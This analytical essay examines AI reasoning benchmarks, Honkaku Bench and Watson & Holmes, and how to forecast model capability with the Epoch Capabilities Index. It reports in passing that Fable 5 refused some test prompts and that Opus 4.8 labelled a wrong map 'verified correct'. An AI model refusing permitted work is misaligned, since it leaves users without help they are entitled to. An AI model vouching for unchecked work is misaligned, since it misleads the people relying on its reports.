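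Opus 4.8 marked its own answers and those of two other Claude models, and Honkaku Bench reports no check of its marks against human markers. Any favouritism wasn't large enough to lift Opus 4.8 or Opus 4.6 clearly above GPT-5.5, so it is unlikely to explain Fable 5's much bigger lead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, independent testers found that Fable 5 refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. This could have lowered Fable 5's score, but Honkaku Bench doesn't mention whether it happened in its runs.

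#### One case in detail

Honkaku Bench's *RPG JUMP* is one of eight cases that anyone can read online. It is roughly 3,500 words long, within the range of the Watson & Holmes cases. Six players are inside a video game whose map shows seven temples. Every 50 minutes, each temple sends everyone inside it, alive or dead, to the nearest other temple, choosing at random if several are equally near. When a boss monster arrives, the game locks each player in the nearest temple. By the time the doors open, two players are dead, and the game announces that one player killed both. Only the killer lies. The solver has to name the killer and reconstruct the killer's route, including where each victim died.

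Solving the puzzle requires knowing which temple is nearest to each of the others. The rules define the nearest temple as the one a player can walk to in the least time, but they don't explain how players walk. The clue to this is a message elsewhere in the story, which reveals that the walks from Temple 106 to Temples 104, 105 and 107 take exactly the same time.

Opus 4.8 used straight-line distances. Fable 5 inferred from the title that characters in such a game move only north, south, east and west, so it measured distances along the grid. The two measures can rank the same temples differently. A temple 3 km east and 4 km north is 5 km away in a straight line and 7 km along the grid. It is therefore nearer than a temple 6 km due east by the first measure and farther by the second.

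According to Honkaku Bench, the three walks from Temple 106 are equal only if they follow the grid. Opus 4.8 had labelled its map "verified correct", but the map therefore contradicted the clue. With the right map, Fable 5 found a temple where the killer could have been alone with both victims.

Both models named the right killer, but Fable 5 scored 16 out of 18 and Opus 4.8 scored 1. A test that marked only the name, as True Detective does, would have given them equal credit. Even Fable 5's answer, at 88.9%, falls below the strict threshold for counting as solved.

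#### Missed clues or bad reasoning?

Honkaku Bench sorted each model's failures into types. For most models, 80–90% of failures were flawed deductions or wrong conclusions, and no model had more than two failures from missed clues. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with 14 failures from incomplete reasoning and correspondingly fewer wrong conclusions. Honkaku Bench concludes that the models find the evidence but reason badly from it.

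Another of its examples doesn't fit that division as clearly. Case 08 is a probability puzzle that depends on what a hand gesture means and what a girl is wearing. Fable 5 took the gesture to mean 12, built a system of numbers around it, and wrote a program that confirmed the system met every stated constraint. Fable 5 scored 5 out of 19, including full marks on the only part that didn't require interpreting the gesture or the clothes. It had reasoned soundly from a misread clue. Whether this counts as a missed clue or a flawed deduction depends on how the categories are defined, and Honkaku Bench doesn't say who did the sorting.

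Zou and Xu provide evidence on the other side. In WORTH, the models' skill at choosing clue sentences often did not match their skill at choosing culprits. Some models found more of the key sentences but still held to a wrong theory, while others accused fewer innocent people but missed key evidence. The models also never chose the sentence that helped to clear a suspect, which looks more like a failure to recognise evidence. But WORTH limits the number of sentences a model can choose, so a model may have noticed that sentence and judged it less important than others.

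Zou and Xu plan an experiment that could help settle this, in which they keep the full story but mark the key sentences. If the models then name the right people, they had been failing to find the evidence. If they still fail, the problem is how they use the evidence.

#### What tools add

Honkaku Bench ran the models in their developers' agent harnesses, software that lets a model use tools and work over many turns. The harnesses raised the average score by 7.8 points compared with a single answer, but didn't increase the share of cases solved, because the gain came from very poor answers becoming middling ones. On numerical puzzles, the models could run a program to check a deduction. On narrative cases, working over many turns sometimes led a model to a wrong theory and a lower score than it had received with a single answer.

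The finding about solved cases is weaker than the one about averages, because an increase from seven solved cases to ten, out of 70, would be hard to tell from luck. Case 08 also shows that a program can check whether a theory is consistent but not whether the solver has read the clue correctly.

### Scores of later models

The Honkaku scoreboard has no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so 34.3% is the best result among five models in mid-2026 and probably understates what the best models can do now. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, shows how quickly such a gap can close. R&D World reports that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%, using an OpenAI adapter that carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The Watson & Holmes prompts discard this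 kind of information.

The human comparison on ARC-AGI-3 is also much better documented. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the participants were about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96.0% of levels, but that figure is a share of levels, not a percentile of people.

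Nobody knows whether Honkaku scores will rise in the same way. A detective case doesn't respond to each move as a game does, so a model gets no sign that its theory is wrong until someone marks its answer.

### Near the top of one test, failing most of another

GPT-5 outscored all five students on Watson & Holmes, while GPT-5.5, a later model, failed 90% of the Honkaku cases. No model has taken both tests, but GPT-5.5 would presumably score at least as high as GPT-5 on Watson & Holmes, so the difference in results needs an explanation.

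This is partly because small error rates compound over long arguments. If a solution has ten steps and a solver gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 80% per step, that falls to 11%. Real steps aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows how a solver can get most steps right and still rarely produce a complete solution. Fable 5 has the same problem in office work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it met the largest share of the marking criteria of any model tested, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

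Watson & Holmes has more lenient scoring than Honkaku Bench, because solvers don't have to justify their answers and good guesses early in a case earn points. In Honkaku Bench, an early hunch earns no credit, and a solver can lose nearly all the marks for a wrong premise.

A percentile also depends on how well people do, and Honkaku Bench reports no human scores. Suppose 100 students attempted its 70 cases, and 95 of them solved three or fewer. A model that solved seven would be at the 95th percentile or higher while failing nine cases in ten. If nearly all the students had solved twenty, the same model would be near the bottom. We can't tell from the published results which scenario is closer to the truth.

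The Watson & Holmes result supports the claim that GPT-5 gives fuller answers, earlier, than the typical computer science student who volunteered for the study. It doesn't support the claim that GPT-5 reasons better than 98% of people, or that it could explain a case as well as a good detective. Honkaku Bench supports the claim that, in June 2026, the best of five models could give a nearly complete argument for about a third of a set of difficult mysteries. It doesn't support the claim that models are worse than people at detective reasoning, although readers might infer this from its conclusion that models mostly can't solve these cases.

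The cases come from a competition with official marking criteria, so its organisers have presumably marked students' entries and may already have the missing human scores. If they released those marks, even without names, Honkaku Bench could report percentiles against people who enter murder-mystery competitions, a much stronger comparison group than five volunteers. Eight of the cases are now public, so new models should be ranked on the other 62.

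## Forecasting from the trend

A forecast for a test like Watson & Holmes should predict a score first and turn it into a percentile at the end. There are four steps:

1. Fit the trend to scores, either on the test's own scale or on a scale that combines many tests.
2. Keep the forecast below the ceiling.
3. Attach an interval that reflects the noise in the scores and the uncertainty in the trend.
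4. Convert the forecast and both ends of the interval into percentiles of the comparison group.

Extrapolating the percentiles directly soon gives impossible values. GPT-4o was at the 15th percentile in May 2024 and o1 at the 77th in December, a rise of 62 points in 218 days. A straight line through those two models reaches the 100th percentile on 8 March 2025 and the 143rd by GPT-5's release.

The percentile rose only from 97 to 98 between o3 and GPT-5, but this small rise isn't a sign of a slowdown, because o3 was already near the top of the scale.

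### A worked example

On the day of GPT-5's release, a researcher could have forecast future best scores by extending the trend from o1 to GPT-5, a rise of 0.69 points a year. A straight line from GPT-5's 2.10 at that rate gives 2.38 on 1 January 2026 and 3.07 by the end of 2026, which is above the maximum mark of 3.

Extrapolating the ratio of a model's score to the points remaining below the ceiling avoids this problem. With a ceiling of 2.45, the ratio was 2.1 for o1 and 6.0 for GPT-5, which is growth of about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would reach 11.6 on 1 January 2026 (a score of 2.26) and 60 at the end of 2026 (a score of 2.41). With a ceiling of 2.60, the two forecasts are 2.29 and 2.51, so the choice of ceiling has little effect on the five-month forecast and a larger effect on the seventeen-month one.

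The forecast depends on o1's score, which comes from one run, and GPT-5's, which is the average of five. Run-to-run noise in those two scores alone puts the forecast for January 2026 between 2.17 and 2.32. The new model's score would be noisy too, so a single run could reasonably come out anywhere from about 2.1 to 2.4. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty because future models would answer the same 37. Both ranges assume that the trend continues, so they are too narrow for anyone who thinks it might change.

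The Student t method puts a score of 2.26 at the 95th percentile, with an interval from the 92nd to the 97th. The published normal curve puts the same score above the 99th, so the choice of curve changes the percentile about as much as the range of plausible scores does. The small number of students matters even more, since GPT-5's percentile could be as low as the 71st.

### Will the test saturate by the end of 2026?

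Leelawat and Griffin forecast that if the recent trend continues, models will close the gap between o3-pro (2.14) and the ceiling by the end of 2026. They don't give a rate. They refer to their chart of score against cost, but presumably meant the one of score against release date.

The gap is 0.31 points, starting from o3-pro's release on 10 June 2025. Here are the dates on which a straight line would close it at three rates that models have actually achieved:

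| Points per year | Where the rate comes from | Reaches 2.45 | Reaches 2.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.69 | o1 to GPT-5 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| 0.38 | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| 0.19 | o3 to GPT-5 | January 2027 | Late 2027 |

To close the gap by the end of 2026, models would need to gain about 0.20 points a year, which is close to the slowest of the three rates. That slowest rate is based on a gain of 0.06 points between o3 and GPT-5, which is smaller than the noise in the comparison. At the rate from o1 to GPT-5, models would have reached the ceiling before the paper came out in February 2026. "By the end of 2026" is therefore a cautious forecast that makes most sense as a latest date.

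Scores probably won't rise to the ceiling in a straight line, because the last few marks are the hardest to get. It is more useful to forecast when the test will stop separating the best models. A reasonable threshold for this is 2.28, which is within one run's uncertainty (0.17) of the ceiling. On the ratio scale, the trend from o1 to GPT-5 passes 2.28 in early February 2026.

Running a strong model from late 2026 on the 37 questions would test all this cheaply. The ratio method forecasts a score of about 2.4. A result of 2.2 would suggest that progress on these cases had slowed, or that the 2.45 ceiling includes too many lucky guesses for any one solver to match. A result of 2.6 would show that the ceiling was too low. The test is best run before 14 January 2027, while GPT-4.1 is still available to grade the answers.

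### A backtest on GPT-5

A backtest makes a forecast using only the data that existed at some past date and compares that forecast with what happened. The most instructive date here is 16 April 2025, when o3 came out. GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.1 were already available. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3 and scored 2.10, at the 98th percentile on the published curve.

| Method | Forecast for GPT-5 | Error | Percentile |
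| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion-model line only | 1.57 | −0.53 | 67 |
| Completion-model line plus the step at o1's release (0.33) | 1.90 | −0.20 | 93 |
| Straight line through o1 and o3 | 2.40 | +0.30 | 99.9 |
| The same two models on the ratio scale | 2.25 | +0.15 | 99.5 |
| No change from o3 | 2.04 | −0.06 | 97 |

The first row shows the forecast someone would have made after studying completion models carefully and ignoring reasoning models. It places GPT-5 only modestly above the average student. Adding the step removes more than half of the error, but the forecast is still too low because reasoning models kept improving faster than completion models.

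The straight line through o1 and o3 is off in the other direction. Those two models came out only 120 days apart, so a small chance variation in either score changes the slope a lot. Allowing for the ceiling halves the error.

The best forecast was that nothing would change. This is weak evidence for always predicting no change, since it is one forecast over less than four months and that rule is bound to fail eventually. It does show that a trend line based on two or three noisy scores can forecast worse than assuming no change.

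Percentiles would also have made the less accurate forecast look better. The straight line through o1 and o3 missed by 0.30 points but by less than two percentile points, while the second method missed by 0.20 points but by five percentile points. Near the top of the scale, measuring errors in percentiles makes overestimates look smaller than underestimates of the same size in points.

### How a combined index gets round the ceiling

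Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short for a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), that a test can only compare models within a limited range of ability, because much weaker models all score about 0% and much stronger ones about 100%. They solve this by linking many tests of different difficulty.

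The statistical model gives each language model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The result is an S-shaped curve that passes 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Here are two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.2:

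| Capability | Test with difficulty 150 | Test with difficulty 170 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 160 | 88% | 12% |
| 170 | 98% | 50% |
| 180 | 99.8% | 88% |

Models at 170 and 180 score almost the same on the easier test but 38 points apart on the harder one. Models around 160 get informative scores on both, so the fit can put the two tests on one scale.

The same thing happens with real tests. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which are harder still. o3-mini, which falls between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 77% on OTIS Mock AIME and 11% on the same FrontierMath tiers, which helps link the two tests.

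Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a rating, and there is no maximum. The fit also estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results.

The index can still saturate unless someone keeps adding harder tests. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100% on ExploitBench, and ARC-AGI-3 has also saturated. Once most tests are saturated, a top model's rating depends on the few that remain. The uncertainty has already grown, from a 90% interval 2.8 points wide for o1 to one 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

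Reducing everything to one number also relies on an assumption that Ho and colleagues call over-simplified. They warn that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks without making them better in general.

### Epoch AI's projection to January 2027

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI extended its trend line for record-setting reasoning models to 1 January 2027, when it reaches 170.0. The 90% prediction interval for the next model to set a record runs from 166.2 to 176.4. To account for uncertainty in the ratings, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark data 500 times and fitted a new line each time. It then added the scatter of individual models around each line, using a Student t distribution, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the combined result.

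Two backtests show when this kind of forecast works. Both use the ratings from September 2026, which differ slightly from those available when each forecast would have been made.

The first forecast uses only the six reasoning records up to GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through them rises 14.0 points a year and gives 162.0 for 9 June 2026. Fable 5, released that day, has a rating of 162.5. Over the seven records after GPT-5, the line was wrong by 1.0 point on average.

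The second forecast fits a line to the five records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. The line rises only 2.3 points a year and gives 131.3 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 150.0. This forecast uses the same method as the first, but developers changed how they built models between the last record it uses and August 2025.

#### Models released since the projection

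By 1 September 2026 the trend line had reached 165.2, but the record was still Fable 5's 162.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, had scored just below that record. A reader of the chart might have suspected a slowdown.

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives a record ECI of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in second place. The trend line projected 167.9 for 9 November, with an interval from 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 is 5.5 points above the line, or nearly five months ahead of it, and only just inside the interval. The 13 models that Epoch AI used to fit the line were all within 2.2 points of it.

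Some of the difference could come from changes in the index. Epoch AI refits all the ratings together whenever it adds data, so a model's rating can change without any new results for that model. DeepSeek-R1's rating has moved from 138.0 to 139.7 since 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 154.0 to 153.1. These shifts are too small to explain a 5.5-point gap, although ratings far above GPT-5's fixed 150 may move more.

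Progress may also have sped up, but one record is not enough to tell. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months, though their simulations had a single clean break and real changes may be messier. If the next few records are also about five points above the trend line, it will be hard to attribute Fable 5.2's rating to luck.

An ECI forecast should also be converted into something concrete, again as the last step. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months.

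### Allowing for another step

The arrival of reasoning models made forecasts from mid-2024 wrong. One way to estimate the chance of another such step is to count past ones. There was one in the three and a half years from GPT-4's release to September 2026. If steps come at random at a constant average rate, the best estimate of that rate is 0.29 a year, which gives a 25% chance of at least one in any given year.

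That 25% is nearly useless as a forecast. A single event in three and a half years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from 0.007 to 1.6 a year, so the chance of a step in the next year could be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The starting point is also biased, since researchers became interested in steps because one had just happened.

The size of the next step is equally hard to guess. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the 2024 acceleration at 90% on the ECI and 40% on METR's time horizons, so even the size of the last change depends on the measure. We also can't predict from that size what developers will discover next.

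Scenarios are more honest because the reader can see the guesses and change them. Here are three for the ECI on 1 January 2027:

| Scenario | ECI |
| --- | --- |
| The line continues at 14 points a year | 170.0 |
| After June 2026, progress falls back to the old 6 points a year | 165.6 |
| The line continues, with another jump like the last one (4.7 points) | 174.7 |

Weighting these scenarios at 60%, 15% and 25% gives an average of 170.5, close to the plain projection. Allowing for a jump mostly widens the forecast range, since an unexpected slowdown is also possible. At the current rate, a jump of 4.7 points equals only about four months of progress.

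The third scenario also lies inside Epoch AI's 90% interval, so one model's rating isn't enough to confirm it. Fable 5.2 is close to that scenario, since the trend line plus a jump gives 172.6 for 9 November. But faster improvement since June could have produced the same rating, and only later releases can show whether it was that or a jump.

Watson & Holmes could not measure another gain as large as the last one (0.33 points), because a score that far above o3-pro's would exceed the estimated ceiling.

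### How much weight a detective test deserves

A detective test adds to a general forecast only if it measures something that other benchmarks miss. Of the 22 models that Leelawat and Griffin tested, 21 have an ECI rating for the same or a very similar version, and the correlation between those ratings and the Watson & Holmes scores is 0.80.

Among the 12 large models, the correlation is 0.94, so the ECI accounts for about 89% of the variation in their detective scores. Part of this correlation reflects release dates, but a large model's ECI is enough to predict its detective score to within about 0.14 points, compared with run-to-run noise of 0.08.

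Small models are different. Eight of the nine score lower on the detective cases than a line through the large models would give, often by half a point or more:

| Model | ECI | Score expected from the large models | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 145.9 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| o3-mini | 141.5 | 1.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 141.1 | 1.59 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 135.8 | 1.30 | 0.66 |

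o3-mini has nearly the same ECI as o1 (142.7), but o1 scored 1.66 on the detective cases. One plausible reason is that many of the ECI's benchmarks test mathematics and coding, which small models can learn to do well, while a detective story also calls on broad knowledge of people and the world. Small models may also lose track of details in a case of several thousand words. Whatever the reason, a buyer who wanted a cheap model for work on narrative evidence would be misled by the ECI alone. Leelawat and Griffin expect their test to remain useful for small models after the best ones have saturated it, and these results support them.

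Watson & Holmes now deserves almost no weight for the best models. A fit to the 12 large models on the ratio scale converts ECI forecasts into detective scores of 2.33 for Fable 5 and 2.41 for Fable 5.2. The two models are 11 points apart on the ECI, more than nine months of progress at the recent rate, but their expected detective scores differ by only 0.08, the same as the noise in a single run. The Student t method would place them at the 96th and 97th percentiles.

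A harder detective test could deserve more weight. In June 2026, the five models on Honkaku Bench had average scores between 42% and 68%, the range where a test separates models best. But the ECI combines about 40 benchmarks, so a fair starting weight for any one of them is 2% or 3%.

A forecast about detective work should rely much more on detective tests than on a general index, because gains on the index don't spread evenly across tasks. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 set the ECI record but scored 60% on HealthBench, where an earlier Claude model scored 62%. On a benchmark of legal work it scored only 7.2%, up from 6.4%.
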